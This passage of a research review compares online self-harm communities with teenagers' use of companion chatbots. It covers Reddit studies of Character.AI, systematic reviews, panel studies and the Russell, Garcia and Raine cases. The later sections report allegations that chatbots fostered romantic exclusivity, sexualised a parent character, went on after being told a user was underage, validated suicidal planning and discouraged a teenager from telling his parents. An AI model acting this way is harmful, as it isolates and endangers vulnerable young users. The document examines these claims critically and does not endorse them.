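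The search terms for the Character.AI study also favoured people who already saw a problem, because they included words such as "addict", "obsess", "unhealthy" and "quit". Teenagers who got bored after a month have little reason to post, nor do those who talk to a bot for six hours a day and see nothing wrong with it. The counts therefore can't show how common any of these experiences is among teenagers who use companion chatbots.

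The way both studies inferred age may also make harm to schoolwork look more prominent than it is. GPT-4o mini used the text of each post to classify whether a teenager had written it. In the larger study, Namvarpour and colleagues checked 1,000 posts and found that the model was right about 95% of those it classed as teenage but missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. Nobody verified any author's age. The model treated references to school, exams and parents as evidence of youth, so a complaint that a chatbot was ruining someone's revision was more likely to enter the sample than one that it was ruining their sleep.

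### Whether "addiction" is the right word

The teenagers often used the word "addicted". To see how well the word fit, Namvarpour and colleagues sorted the Character.AI posts using a model that defines behavioural addiction by six components.

| Component | Meaning | Most common form in the 318 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The activity clashes with other parts of life or with the person's own wishes | Frustration at their own use (60 posts) |
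| Salience | It dominates thoughts and routines | Attachment to a bot (43) |
| Withdrawal | Being without it is unpleasant | Upset at updates to the service (22) |
| Relapse | The person stops and then returns | Descriptions of returning (15) |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Use that began casually and became serious (13) |
| Mood modification | It changes how the person feels | Using bots to feel better (13) |

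All six components appear, but some of the matches are loose. Only five of the posts under tolerance described using the app more and more, which an enthusiastic user might do without coming to harm. Most of the posts under withdrawal concern a change the company made. Being upset because a favourite character disappeared is closer to missing someone than to craving, and only five posts described thinking about the bots after quitting. Conflict is the best documented component, though it includes shame, which depends partly on what other people think of talking to bots.

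Namvarpour and colleagues accept that the addiction model may oversimplify, and they prefer the term "overreliance". The choice of term affects what kind of help seems appropriate. Cutting down is the obvious remedy for addiction, but a teenager who uses the app as a substitute for a missing parent or friend would still lack that person after cutting down.

Accounts of stopping give some support to the second view. In 18 posts, teenagers used the app less once they had new friends, a relationship or other things to do, and some barely noticed the change. Social compensation theory predicts this, but the teenagers may also have made friends because they had already cut down. In another 40 posts, teenagers wanted to stop because they increasingly felt it was harmful. One teenager had spent a whole summer talking to AI and was no closer to the real relationship they wanted.

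### When the service changes

A companion chatbot can change or disappear overnight because of a decision its users have no part in. In the larger study by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. Another felt that a character had died when an update changed its personality, although the account and the old conversations were still there. Users missed small things, such as particular emojis and phrases.

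In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the usual menu. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and after a backlash OpenAI restored it for paying users. One user in the larger study compared an update that disrupted a conversation to an unwanted breakup.

Knowing that a change is coming may not make it easier. One teenager in the Character.AI study could not sleep for fear that their "lover" would be gone by morning, and wrote that both of them were terrified. The character's messages had evidently expressed fear too. A person about to lose touch with a 15-year-old could at least explain what was happening and suggest someone else to talk to.

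Some users tried to protect themselves from losing a companion by copying old conversations to a new account or rebuilding the character on another service. One used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform because waiting for access was unbearable. A rebuilt character often did not feel like the same one. Other users kept renewing a paid plan because they could not face losing access, so the company earned money from their attachment. Namvarpour and colleagues propose that users should be able to transfer or delete a companion's memories and that companions should never act hurt when someone leaves. They acknowledge that giving users more control could also deepen their attachment.

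The same kind of change to a chatbot can affect users in opposite ways. In 22 Character.AI posts, users were upset by updates, while 17 posts described losing interest because new filters had made the bots dull or restrictive. Losing interest may have freed some teenagers from a habit they disliked, but the posts don't show whether they had anywhere else to take their problems. In the larger study, one user had managed their mental health with an app until they lost access for being a minor. Other users accepted limits on sexual content for teenagers but objected to losing comfort and creative play as well.

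Self-harm forums also close or change their rules, and members may lose years of conversation, but they can sometimes find one another elsewhere. A chatbot character exists only as long as the company runs the software that produces it.

### Characters that users make

Companion platforms let users write their own characters, each with a name, a personality and a relationship to the user. Many of the characters in these studies gave users something specific they lacked. Several teenagers had created parent characters, and one described a bot as the kind of father they could feel safe with. Some of these teenagers asked other Reddit users whether it was healthy to rely on a bot for guidance that a parent would normally give.

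User-made characters complicate the argument that a chatbot cannot be a peer. ChatGPT does not usually present itself as a fellow teenager who self-harms, but a user could write a character who does. Such a character could treat self-harm as a normal part of the day, or disordered eating as an achievement, as some members of online communities do. It would resemble the user, which is important in social learning theory, and there would be no other members to disagree with it. Where platforms let users share characters, one person's character could also spread those norms to people who had never visited a forum.

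Neither of the Reddit studies was designed to look for characters of this kind, so they can't be used to estimate how many exist or how they affect users. But some users in the studies felt themselves becoming like the characters they often played, one of them to an uncomfortable degree. Another sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in life or in a chat. If playing a role can affect someone's sense of who they are, a role built around self-harm deserves particular concern.

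Characters also do not reliably stay in the role that users give them. One user who had created a parent figure found that it kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told a bot that they were underage, and it carried on. Someone who writes a character to help them resist self-harm therefore can't be sure that it will keep doing so. A character that begins by joking about self-harm might also become more careful if the platform's safeguards intervene.

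### Which community processes reappear

Whitlock and colleagues suggested that members of self-harm communities might be less keen to stop self-harming if they could lose their friends by stopping. The 22-year-old whom Thorn and colleagues interviewed felt that the group's empathy had depended on continuing to self-harm or post about it. Attached users of companion chatbots also face a loss if they stop using the app, but a chatbot may be the safer confidant in this respect because a teenager can give up self-harm and keep the chatbot.

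SharpTalk members felt a duty not to let one another down, which could be a reason not to self-harm. One user in the larger study by Namvarpour and colleagues felt a similar duty to a chatbot, and felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. That guilt discouraged an ordinary teenage romance without protecting anyone.

The studies don't clearly show anything like the way members of self-harm communities compete over who is most unwell, or the satisfaction they get from helping someone else. Users did look after their AI characters, reminding them of forgotten details and worrying about leaving them, but this helped no one.

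Several problems are new with AI, or at least much larger than on a forum. An update can change the character of an AI that a user has become close to, and the user may have to pay a monthly fee to keep the relationship. Real people get tired and disagree, which may be frustrating at one in the morning but gives a teenager some practice with how people behave. The user who found it harder for real people to meet their expectations had lost some tolerance for this tiredness and disagreement.

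Researchers do not know whether conversations with AI normalise self-harm. To find out, they would need to follow teenagers' conversations with chatbots about self-harm over many months, and none of these studies did that. OpenAI estimated how many conversations show signs of danger but did not measure changes in attitudes, and the Reddit studies concentrate on attachment to the chatbot.

Teenagers also looked to other people to interrupt their chatbot use. In 36 of the 318 Character.AI posts, they asked other Reddit users how to quit. They were worried about a habit they found embarrassing and turned to strangers who shared it. People give much the same reason for joining self-harm communities. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest building anonymous peer groups into companion apps, but have not tested the idea. Such groups could develop and pass on their own norms. A newcomer who reads dozens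 of posts about addiction and relapse may come to see an ordinary habit as an addiction, or may recognise a serious problem for the first time.

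## Whether these spaces change self-harm or attract those already at risk

People who use self-harm communities self-harm much more than others their age. People who already self-harm may seek the communities out (selection), or the communities may lead their members to self-harm more (influence). Influence could also help members stop. The same two explanations apply to teenagers who confide in a chatbot. Both can be true at once, and researchers can rarely distinguish them with a single survey.

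### How a forum with no effect can look harmful or helpful

In an invented example, a town has 10,000 teenagers, 1,000 of whom self-harm. When a self-harm forum opens, 200 of these 1,000 join because they want to talk to people who understand. Another 90 join from the 9,000 who do not self-harm. The forum has no effect on anyone. Over the next year, four in ten of the teenagers who self-harm stop, and one in 30 of the others start, among members and non-members alike.

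| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teenagers | 290 | 9,710 |
| Self-harm when the forum opens | 200 (69%) | 800 (8%) |
| Self-harm a year later | 123 (42%) | 777 (8%) |

At the start, forum members are more than eight times as likely as non-members to self-harm, and a year later they are still about five times as likely. A survey at either point would make the forum look dangerous. To find that it has no effect, a researcher has to compare members with non-members who started in the same position. Among those who self-harmed at the start, 60% of members and 60% of non-members still do a year later.

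The forum can also look helpful. Eighty of the 200 members who self-harmed have stopped. They would have stopped without the forum, but many of them might credit it if a researcher asked.

It is harder to find real teenagers who started in the same position. Suppose most of those who joined the forum had been self-harming every week, while most of those who stayed away had done it once. A researcher who recorded only whether they had ever self-harmed would put them all in one category. The members would do worse over the year because they were already in more trouble, and the researcher could mistake this for an effect of the forum.

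### What seven systematic reviews could conclude

In a systematic review, researchers search for every study that meets criteria set in advance. Seven reviews published between 2013 and 2023 deal with self-harm online. The later reviews had many more studies to draw on, but hardly any of those studies could test cause and effect.

*The Power of the Web* (Daine, Hawton and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 14 studies of people under 25. Nine reported positive influences of the internet and 12 reported negative ones, so several reported both. In one study, use of discussion forums was associated with increases in suicidal ideation, while use of social networking sites was not. Daine and colleagues could not separate cause from effect in such associations. They also noted that results varied with method. Eight of the 12 studies with negative findings were purely quantitative, compared with two of the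 nine with positive findings.

Three years later, Dyson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, but none of the most rigorous followed users' self-harm over time. One study covered 9,990 members of communities about suicidal ideation on Mixi, a Japanese social network. Members were more likely to have suicidal thoughts if a larger share of their contacts did. Contagion would produce this pattern, but so would people befriending others who feel as they do.

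Another study in both reviews followed 20 distressed young people on a forum for three months. The more active members were less distressed in later months, but the group's overall distress did not fall, so the active members may have been coping better from the start rather than benefiting from taking part.

Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2017) updated Daine's review to 46 studies in *A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm*. They classed 18 as negative, 11 as positive and 17 as mixed. They concluded that online behaviour had significant potential for harm, partly because the negative studies had more participants in total (119,524) than the positive ones (38,191).

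The totals are very weak evidence about self-harm communities, because almost 99% of the participants in the negative studies took part in research on general internet use or "internet addiction", much of it in schools. The 14 articles about forums had 572 participants in total. Marchant and colleagues point out that forum studies, which recruited almost exclusively on forums, tended to find benefits, while surveys of the general population tended to find harm.

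*Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (2021), by the same research group, reviewed 19 studies of images and videos. In interviews, users described pictures that set off an urge to self-harm and pictures that relieved one. Two of the studies looked for signs of imitation in the timing of events:

- On Instagram, pictures of wounds received about twice as many comments as other self-harm pictures, and worse injuries received more. This fits the theory that attention rewards self-harm. But the timing of the posts showed no sign that one led to another.
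- In Ontario, researchers examined emergency department visits for suicidal thoughts and self-harm among people aged 11 to 17. The rate did not change significantly after a video by a girl who had died by suicide received wide publicity.

These results are evidence against widespread imitation. They cannot rule out an effect on a small number of vulnerable teenagers, who would barely show up in the figures for a whole province.

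*Self-harm and suicidal content online, harmful or helpful?* (Brennan, Saraiva and colleagues, 2022) included 87 studies. Most described posts. Six were experiments, and only three questioned the same participants more than once. In one experiment with 61 people who had self-harmed, hopeful YouTube messages improved attitudes to recovery, while hopeless messages did not make people more hopeless about it.

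Brennan and colleagues conclude that, apart from explicit instructions or encouragement, the effect of most content depends on who sees it and how they feel at the time. If they are right, a study could find an average effect of zero even though the content helped some people and harmed others.

*Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm*, another review from 2022, examined whether peer support works. It included ten studies, none with a control group. In the online studies that asked users about changes in their self-harm, between 41% and 50% said it had decreased. In one of these, 46% reported no change and 10% an increase. These figures are encouraging, but without control groups they can't show that peer support caused the decrease. In the invented town, 40% of the members who self-harmed had stopped, even though the forum had helped none of them.

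*Research Review* (Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues, 2023) reports the most negative-sounding result: all 15 studies it covered found harmful effects of viewing self-harm images online, including worse self-harm and comparison with other people's injuries. Nine of the 15 also found protective effects, such as a weaker urge to self-harm. None established that the images caused these effects, and the review calls for more studies that follow people over time and rely less on participants' memories.

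*Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* explains that a test of contagion has to measure what people are exposed to and then observe what happens to them. Analyzing more posts would not do this, so it would not show whether these spaces change self-harm or attract those already at risk.

### Studies that question the same people more than once

A panel study surveys the same people at intervals. Of the three such studies that Brennan and colleagues found, one suggested that exposure to self-harm content might raise the risk of self-harm. Florian Arendt, Sebastian Scherr and Dan Romer surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 in May 2018 and again in June.

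*Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*, a summary by Romer's institute, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 43% of participants had seen self-harm on Instagram. Those participants were more likely than the others to report self-harm a month later, even after the researchers accounted for earlier self-harm. The research article, *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media*, reports similar associations with suicidal ideation and emotional disturbance.

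The study is valuable because it measured exposure first and made some allowance for selection. Whether that allowance was enough depends on how well the survey measured the seriousness of earlier self-harm. The participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited them on gaming sites and told them that suicide was one of the survey's subjects, and more than 80% of them were female.

Of those who had seen self-harm posts, 80% said they had come across them by accident, but they may still have been at higher risk beforehand than people who never see such posts. The Australian survey *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* points out that recommendation algorithms respond to what a person has done before. Someone who once looked for help with self-harm may later be shown pictures of it without searching.

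*First Do No Harm* (Scherr and Reinemann, 2016), a German panel study, suggests that online forums attract people already at risk. It surveyed 1,377 adults twice, a month apart. Those who were more suicidal in the first survey used online health forums and support groups more a month later. The study found no evidence that using the forums made people more suicidal.

Scherr and Reinemann take this as evidence that forums could help prevent suicide. That goes too far, because the result shows where suicidal people went, not whether it helped them. The survey also had only one question about forum use, which covered all kinds of health forums, so it could easily have missed the effects of self-harm forums.

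The two panel studies can both be right. A person might go to a forum because she feels suicidal and also feel worse after seeing a picture on Instagram. A Japanese panel study that Scherr and Reinemann describe found both patterns among 850 people surveyed three months apart. Visiting websites about suicide methods was associated with more suicidal ideation, and ideation was associated with more internet use. But the statistical model meant to test which came first did not fit the data, so the researcher could report only associations measured at the same time, and these were weak.

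### Activity and self-harm on TalkLife

None of these panel studies measured what people did inside a self-harm community. Kruzan, Whitlock and Bazarova (2021), in *Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App*, came much closer by studying 268 TalkLife users, aged 13 to 38, over four months. Software identified people who seemed to have posted about self-harm and invited them to complete weekly surveys. The researchers combined 697 of these surveys with the app's record of each person's activity.

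Users put trigger warnings on posts that might upset others or make them want to self-harm. Kruzan and colleagues counted how often each person published a post with a warning and how often they dismissed a warning to read another user's post.

| In weeks when users did more of this | Thoughts of self-harm | Intention to self-harm | Self-harm | Ability to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting, commenting and reacting | Less likely | Weaker | No clear link | No clear link |
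| Publishing posts with trigger warnings | More likely | No clear link | More likely | No clear link |
| Opening posts with trigger warnings | No clear link | Stronger | No clear link | Greater |

The first row is the most encouraging. Each step up a logarithmic scale of activity was associated with 36% lower odds of thoughts of self-harm (odds ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.90). But more active users were not detectably less likely to self-harm. An app could plausibly make the thoughts less frequent without preventing the act, or the study may have been too small to find a difference.

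In the second row, the odds ratio for self-harm is 5.37, but the interval runs from 1.25 to 23.05, so the true association could be slight or very large. The researchers, who describe the work as exploratory, also began with 31 variables and removed the weaker ones step by step, which makes chance findings more likely.

The third row looks contradictory. Kruzan and colleagues suggest that people with a strong intention to self-harm may open distressing posts to deter themselves from self-harm, and then feel more able to resist. Some users in other studies say they do this. If so, looking at such content would sometimes be both a sign of danger and a way of coping with it.

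Although the study lasted for months, it cannot show whether activity on the app or self-harm came first, because the researchers compared the past week's self-harm, which participants reported in each survey, with app activity in that same week. Someone who published a distressing post on Tuesday may have self-harmed on Monday. Kruzan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using such posts as a cue to check on the person, which would make sense in either case.

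They also consider whether the active users were simply doing better to begin with. They think this less likely, because people who visit online communities are often at an early stage of trying to change and are likely to have more thoughts of self-harm than average. That argument compares people who use such communities with people who don't, so it does not explain why some TalkLife users are more active than others. A teenager having a slightly better week may have more energy to answer other people's posts. A randomised trial, such as the one researchers have run on TalkLife, avoids this problem because chance decides which group each person is in.

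### What people say the content did to them

Researchers can also ask people directly whether online content affected them. The Australian survey questioned 3,549 people in early 2024, including 895 aged 15 to 25. About half of all respondents had seen content about self-harm or suicide on social media. Of these, 63.3% said the content had worsened their mood and 3.2% said it had improved their mood.

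In one survey, 16.9% of respondents who had seen self-harm content and had a history of self-harm said they had self-harmed as a result. The odds of this were about four times higher for young people than for older adults. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, more than three quarters of respondents with a history of self-harm said they had self-harmed more severely because of content they had seen. The surveys asked slightly different questions, but such a large gap probably also reflects who chose to answer.

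These reports shouldn't be dismissed, but a person who knows that a post gave her an idea still cannot know whether she would have self-harmed that night without seeing it. Of the 91 Australians who said content had led them to self-harm, 63 had done so in the same or a similar way to what they had seen. For some of them, the content may have changed how they hurt themselves but not whether they did. That could still be serious, because some forms of self-harm are much more dangerous than others.

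The survey also provides some evidence that such content attracts young people already at risk. Compared with other young people, those who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm had 2.65 times the odds of having seen it and about seven times the odds of having searched for it. However, the survey took place only once, so it can't rule out that some of them saw the content before their difficulties began.

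Posting had more mixed effects than viewing. Of the 145 respondents who had created content about self-harm or suicide, 32.4% said that doing so had stopped them from self-harming, while 26.2% said it had increased their desire to self-harm. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show which effect was larger overall.

### Whether distress comes before dependence on AI

Researchers have barely begun to separate whether distress leads people to confide in AI from whether confiding in AI adds to their distress. Most studies, including those by Sehgal and colleagues and by Varadarajan and colleagues, measured distress only once, so their results could fit either explanation.

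One panel study, published in 2024, did test which came first. Researchers twice surveyed 3,843 adolescents with an average age of 13. The share who met the researchers' definition of AI dependence rose from 17.1% to 24.2% between the two surveys.

They analysed the answers with a cross-lagged panel model, which tests both directions. It estimates whether people with more mental health problems at the first survey are more dependent on AI at the second than their earlier dependence would predict. It also estimates whether people who are more dependent at first later have more mental health problems than expected. Mental health problems predicted later dependence, but not the reverse.

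Using AI to escape from problems or for social reasons helped explain the link, but using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not. This fits social compensation theory and the Reddit posts about Character.AI. The researchers concluded that excessive panic about AI dependence was unnecessary.

The study gives some reassurance about the average adolescent, but it measured general mental health problems rather than self-harm, and dependence on AI rather than confiding in it. In a sample of thousands, serious harm to a few dozen people could leave the average almost unchanged.

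The design is also weak because, with only two surveys, this kind of model cannot properly separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. Some teenagers are consistently more anxious than others, and they may also consistently use AI more. To find out whether a particular girl uses a chatbot more after her mood drops, or feels worse after using it more, researchers need at least three surveys and preferably many.

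Earlier research on the internet suggests that online activity and self-harm could each increase the other. In a survey of 795 Korean students included in Marchant's 2017 review, a statistical model linked problematic internet use to suicidal ideation in both directions. But the survey took place only once, so the model had to assume the order of events.

No published study appears to have followed teenagers from before they began confiding in a chatbot and recorded whether they later self-harmed. Such a study would have to be large. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers followed 1,000 teenagers who had never self-harmed, that 12% of them confided in AI, and that 5% of teenagers normally start to self-harm within a year. If confiding had no effect, about six of the 120 who confided would be expected to start. If it raised the risk by half, the expected number would be nine, and a difference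 of three could easily be due to chance.

Researchers would also need to compare teenagers who tell a chatbot about their distress with equally distressed teenagers who tell a friend, a forum or nobody. Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would reveal little about confiding, because so many teenagers use it for schoolwork. Telling a chatbot might be better than telling nobody but worse than telling a friend.

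### What the evidence allows one to say about cause

Self-harm communities almost certainly attract people who already self-harm, since most of the people Harris and Roberts surveyed were doing so when they first visited a site. So the fact that members self-harm more than other people is not evidence that a community harms them.

However, selection also means that the people most likely to see self-harm content are often those most likely to be affected by it. A 15-year-old who already self-harms might search for help, see pictures that make her feel worse, and then search again. A study showing that distress leads teenagers to this content would not rule out that the content also adds to their distress.

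The evidence for a harmful influence is strongest for images on social media, where both a panel study and many people's own accounts support it. That evidence can't be applied directly to written conversations on a moderated forum. The evidence that such forums reduce self-harm is no stronger, since it consists mainly of members' own impressions and the TalkLife finding about thoughts, which did not extend to self-harm itself. Present evidence doesn't show whether the average member of a self-harm community self-harms more or less because of it.

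Among young adolescents, mental health problems seem to come before dependence on AI more often than they follow it. It is unknown whether confiding in a chatbot makes a teenager more or less likely to self-harm, and research on online self-harm communities cannot settle the question.

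## What inquests and lawsuits add

The record of an inquest or a lawsuit covers one person, sometimes message by message over many months, in far more detail than a panel study collects on each of its hundreds of participants. It can show how a teenager first came to mention suicidal thoughts, what the platform or chatbot did next, and what was happening at home and at school at the time. Courts can also get data that companies do not give to researchers. In the study by Bye and colleagues, the London patients chose which images to hand over, while an inquest can use company logs and a police examination of a phone.

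Case records cannot show how often something happens. The three cases below all ended in a death, and nobody compiles a file on a teenager who saved the same pictures or had the same conversations and then got better. For the same reason, case records cannot show what would have happened without the platform or chatbot. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a file compiled to examine one possible cause will contain more about that cause than about the others.

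Inquests and lawsuits also have different purposes. In England, a coroner has to reach a conclusion about how someone died. According to Leigh Day, the law firm that represented Molly Russell's family, the main issues in a possible suicide are whether the person acted deliberately and intended to die. In an American civil lawsuit, a family accuses a company and each side selects evidence for its own case. If they settle, no court decides what happened.

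(Anyone whom these accounts distress can call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain, or 988 in the United States, at any hour.)

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. The inquest into her death ended in September 2022. It heard that in her last six months she had liked, saved or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram, 2,100 of them about depression, self-harm or suicide, according to The Independent's *Molly Russell*.

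That is about one post in eight, or 11 to 12 a day on average. *A tragedy foretold*, by Hardy, Swerling and colleagues, reports that she engaged with such posts on all but 12 days of the six months and sometimes watched many distressing videos in one night. On Pinterest, a site for collecting images, she saved 469 items to a mostly bleak collection and 155 to a more hopeful one.

It is much less clear how much of this she had looked for. According to the trade publication Campaign Asia, police evidence showed that Instagram had recommended 476 accounts to her, of which 34 (7%) had sad or depressive content. That is a lower share than among the posts she engaged with, but one account can supply hundreds of posts, and Instagram also shows people material in other ways. Pinterest also sent her emails with subject lines such as "10 depression pins you might like".

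The inquest's data had large gaps. Sky News' *The digital trail that sheds light on final months of Molly* (2022) explains that Instagram no longer held anything from before the last six months of Molly's life, so nobody knows when or how she first came across this material. The family's solicitor, Varney (2022), writes in *A family's battle against the tech giants* that Meta, which owns Instagram, disclosed only what Molly had liked, saved or shared, while Pinterest also disclosed the images she had paused on. If Instagram showed her something she had not asked for and she scrolled past it, the inquest would have had no record of it.

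The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes led to "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which she had not requested, though he did not estimate how much.

Walker formally concluded that she died from self-harm while affected by depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He did not think it would be "safe" to leave suicide as the conclusion, The Independent reported. He found that the content had probably harmed her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". That phrase means the contribution was not trivial, but it doesn't specify the size.

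In the coroner's account, the content affected a girl who was already ill. This fits both selection and influence, since her depression may have drawn her to the posts, which may then have made it worse. Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist who gave expert evidence, thought the material had probably put her at risk, according to *Molly's Inquest*, a summary by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family and friends set up. But neither he nor anyone else could observe what would have happened if she had not seen the material.

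Meta's head of health and wellbeing, Elizabeth Lagone, told the inquest that such posts were often cries for help and that removing them could silence people. She also conceded that some of the posts shown in court had broken Instagram's rules. Her argument is close to Lavis and Winter's, but the benefits they describe come largely from other users' replies. The published evidence describes Molly collecting posts and writing to celebrities but contains little about any exchanges with other young people who self-harmed, so she may have seen the material without getting much of the support.

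Two weeks after the inquest, Walker issued a report to prevent future deaths, which a coroner writes when an investigation reveals a continuing risk. He listed six concerns. Platforms did not separate children from adults, verify ages or control content by age. They used algorithms to supply content together with adverts. Parents could not see or control what a child viewed, and could not link a child's account to their own to monitor it.

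He recommended that the government consider setting up an independent regulator and reviewing matters such as whether platforms should keep the material that children view. Recipients of such a report have 56 days to respond, but their response may explain why they propose to do nothing. The official page for Walker (2022), the report on Molly Russell, includes responses from the government department, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter.

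### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. She also sued the company's two founders and Google.

Her allegations appear in *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She alleges that Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mainly to characters based on a fantasy television series, and the exchanges were romantic and at times sexual. He spent more time alone, left a school basketball team and did worse in class. He died in February 2024.

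Character Technologies said it cared deeply about users' safety, according to the Free Speech Center. In court, it argued that the US First Amendment's free speech protections ruled out the claims. A Google spokesperson said the company had not been involved in developing Character.AI's products, according to ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged that the defendants had a duty to reduce a foreseeable risk.

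None of this established what happened to Sewell. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at this early stage, the judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would support a claim. News reports that quote the order's account of his life are therefore quoting his mother's allegations.

The parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Dawn reported that the terms were not public. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants settled four other cases at the same time. As of December 2026, there was no public sign that either side had reopened Garcia's case, but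 it is unclear whether they had completed the settlement. A settlement isn't an admission, and the allegations remain untested.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by their lawyers at Tech Justice Law, alleges that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents are suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

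OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reports that the company accuses him of misusing the service and cites terms of use that require parental consent for under-18s and prohibit queries about self-harm. OpenAI says the full chat history shows that ChatGPT prompted him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI filed the complete transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either account. We can't interpret the number of prompts without knowing how many messages the teenager sent, what ChatGPT wrote between the prompts and how he responded. The family also selected its excerpts, and even a damaging exchange can look different when read alongside the hundreds around it.

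No court has decided which account is right. In early 2026, a judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen lawsuits by July and that the litigation could last for years. As of December 2026, the Raines' case appeared not to have gone to trial.

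*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in October. A well-publicised case can prompt other families to sue over earlier events, so the rising number of lawsuits does not show that deaths are becoming more common.

### How disclosure began

According to the families, Adam first used a chatbot for homework help and Sewell first used one to talk with fictional characters, not to discuss suicidal thoughts, although one of the other characters Sewell used claimed to be a licensed therapist. If either boy had been surveyed in his first week about whether he used AI for emotional support, he would probably have said no. Most teenagers who use chatbots for schoolwork never go on to talk to them about suicidal thoughts, but questions about why people start using AI will miss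 those who do.

Molly's disclosure was gradual too. In December 2016, she opened an anonymous Twitter account and shared a post from an account that published quotations about depression. Her first post of her own, two months later, was a line from someone else's poem, according to the BBC's *In her own words*. Later she told several celebrities directly how bad she felt, and one of them that she could not turn to anyone she loved. Anonymity and distance seem to have helped her write, as Suler's theory predicts, but the people she wrote to had huge followings and did not reply. She would probably have had a better chance of a reply on a small moderated forum such as SharpTalk.

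### Towards or away from other people

All three records contain a claim that something on the screen drew the teenager away from people who might have helped, but only the claim about Molly is a finding. Walker concluded that some of the content she saw discouraged talking to them. He also found that the sites "normalised her condition" by giving a narrow view of it without balance. Some content presented self-harm and suicide as the inevitable result of a condition nobody could recover from. This is bleaker than the normalisation on forums, where members treat self-harm as routine but may also celebrate stopping.

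Garcia alleges that a character asked Sewell to be faithful to it and not to encourage romantic interest from other women. That resembles the case of the Reddit user who felt guilty towards a chatbot about pursuing someone at school. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines allege that ChatGPT dissuaded Adam from telling his parents about his thoughts. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to contact crisis services and people he trusted.

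Both of these accounts could be true. Over months of conversation, a chatbot can recommend talking to a trusted adult one evening and treat a wish for secrecy as reasonable on another. The percentages in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues imply that some adults received both kinds of reply.

### Warnings and what followed them

Varney saw no warning screens when she opened the Instagram links that Meta had disclosed, and she thinks it highly unlikely that Molly ever saw one. This evidence is indirect because Varney viewed the posts years later. Tech Justice Law, which also represents Sewell's parents, alleges that Character.AI activated no meaningful safeguard when he expressed suicidal thoughts, and that the chatbot kept returning to the subject.

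The Raines argue that ChatGPT should have done more than refer Adam to crisis help. If OpenAI's count is right, he received far more referrals than a forum moderator would be likely to post, and they did not prevent his death. Referrals may still help other people, who would not appear in lawsuits. The Raines' complaint says that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. Cutting off a conversation could leave a frightened teenager with nobody to talk to, so the argument for doing so needs evidence from more than one case.

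### Who else knew

Molly's family noticed that she spent more time in her room, and her father once made her promise to tell him if she ever needed to talk. They did not know about the Twitter account. Her school had warned pupils about social media but did not know the extent of what she was seeing.

Sewell's parents knew that something was wrong and took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. According to the lawsuit, the therapist thought social media was the problem and did not know that Sewell used Character.AI. His parents took his phone away without knowing what he was using it for. If this account is accurate, he had a therapist and parents who were paying attention, but none of them knew to ask about a chatbot.

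In Adam's case, the public record has less about what other people noticed, but the claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents implies that they did not know about his suicidal thoughts. In each case, a company held a record of months of activity that the family saw only after the death. These accounts do not establish whether any employee read that record while the teenager was alive.

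## Experiments on peer support and on how a chatbot talks

Randomised experiments can separate selection from influence, but those done so far have been short, and few have involved people who self-harm. One tested a peer support app with young people who engaged in non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI). The others varied how a chatbot talks or compared a chatbot with a person, mostly among adults not selected for distress.

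### A trial of the TalkLife app

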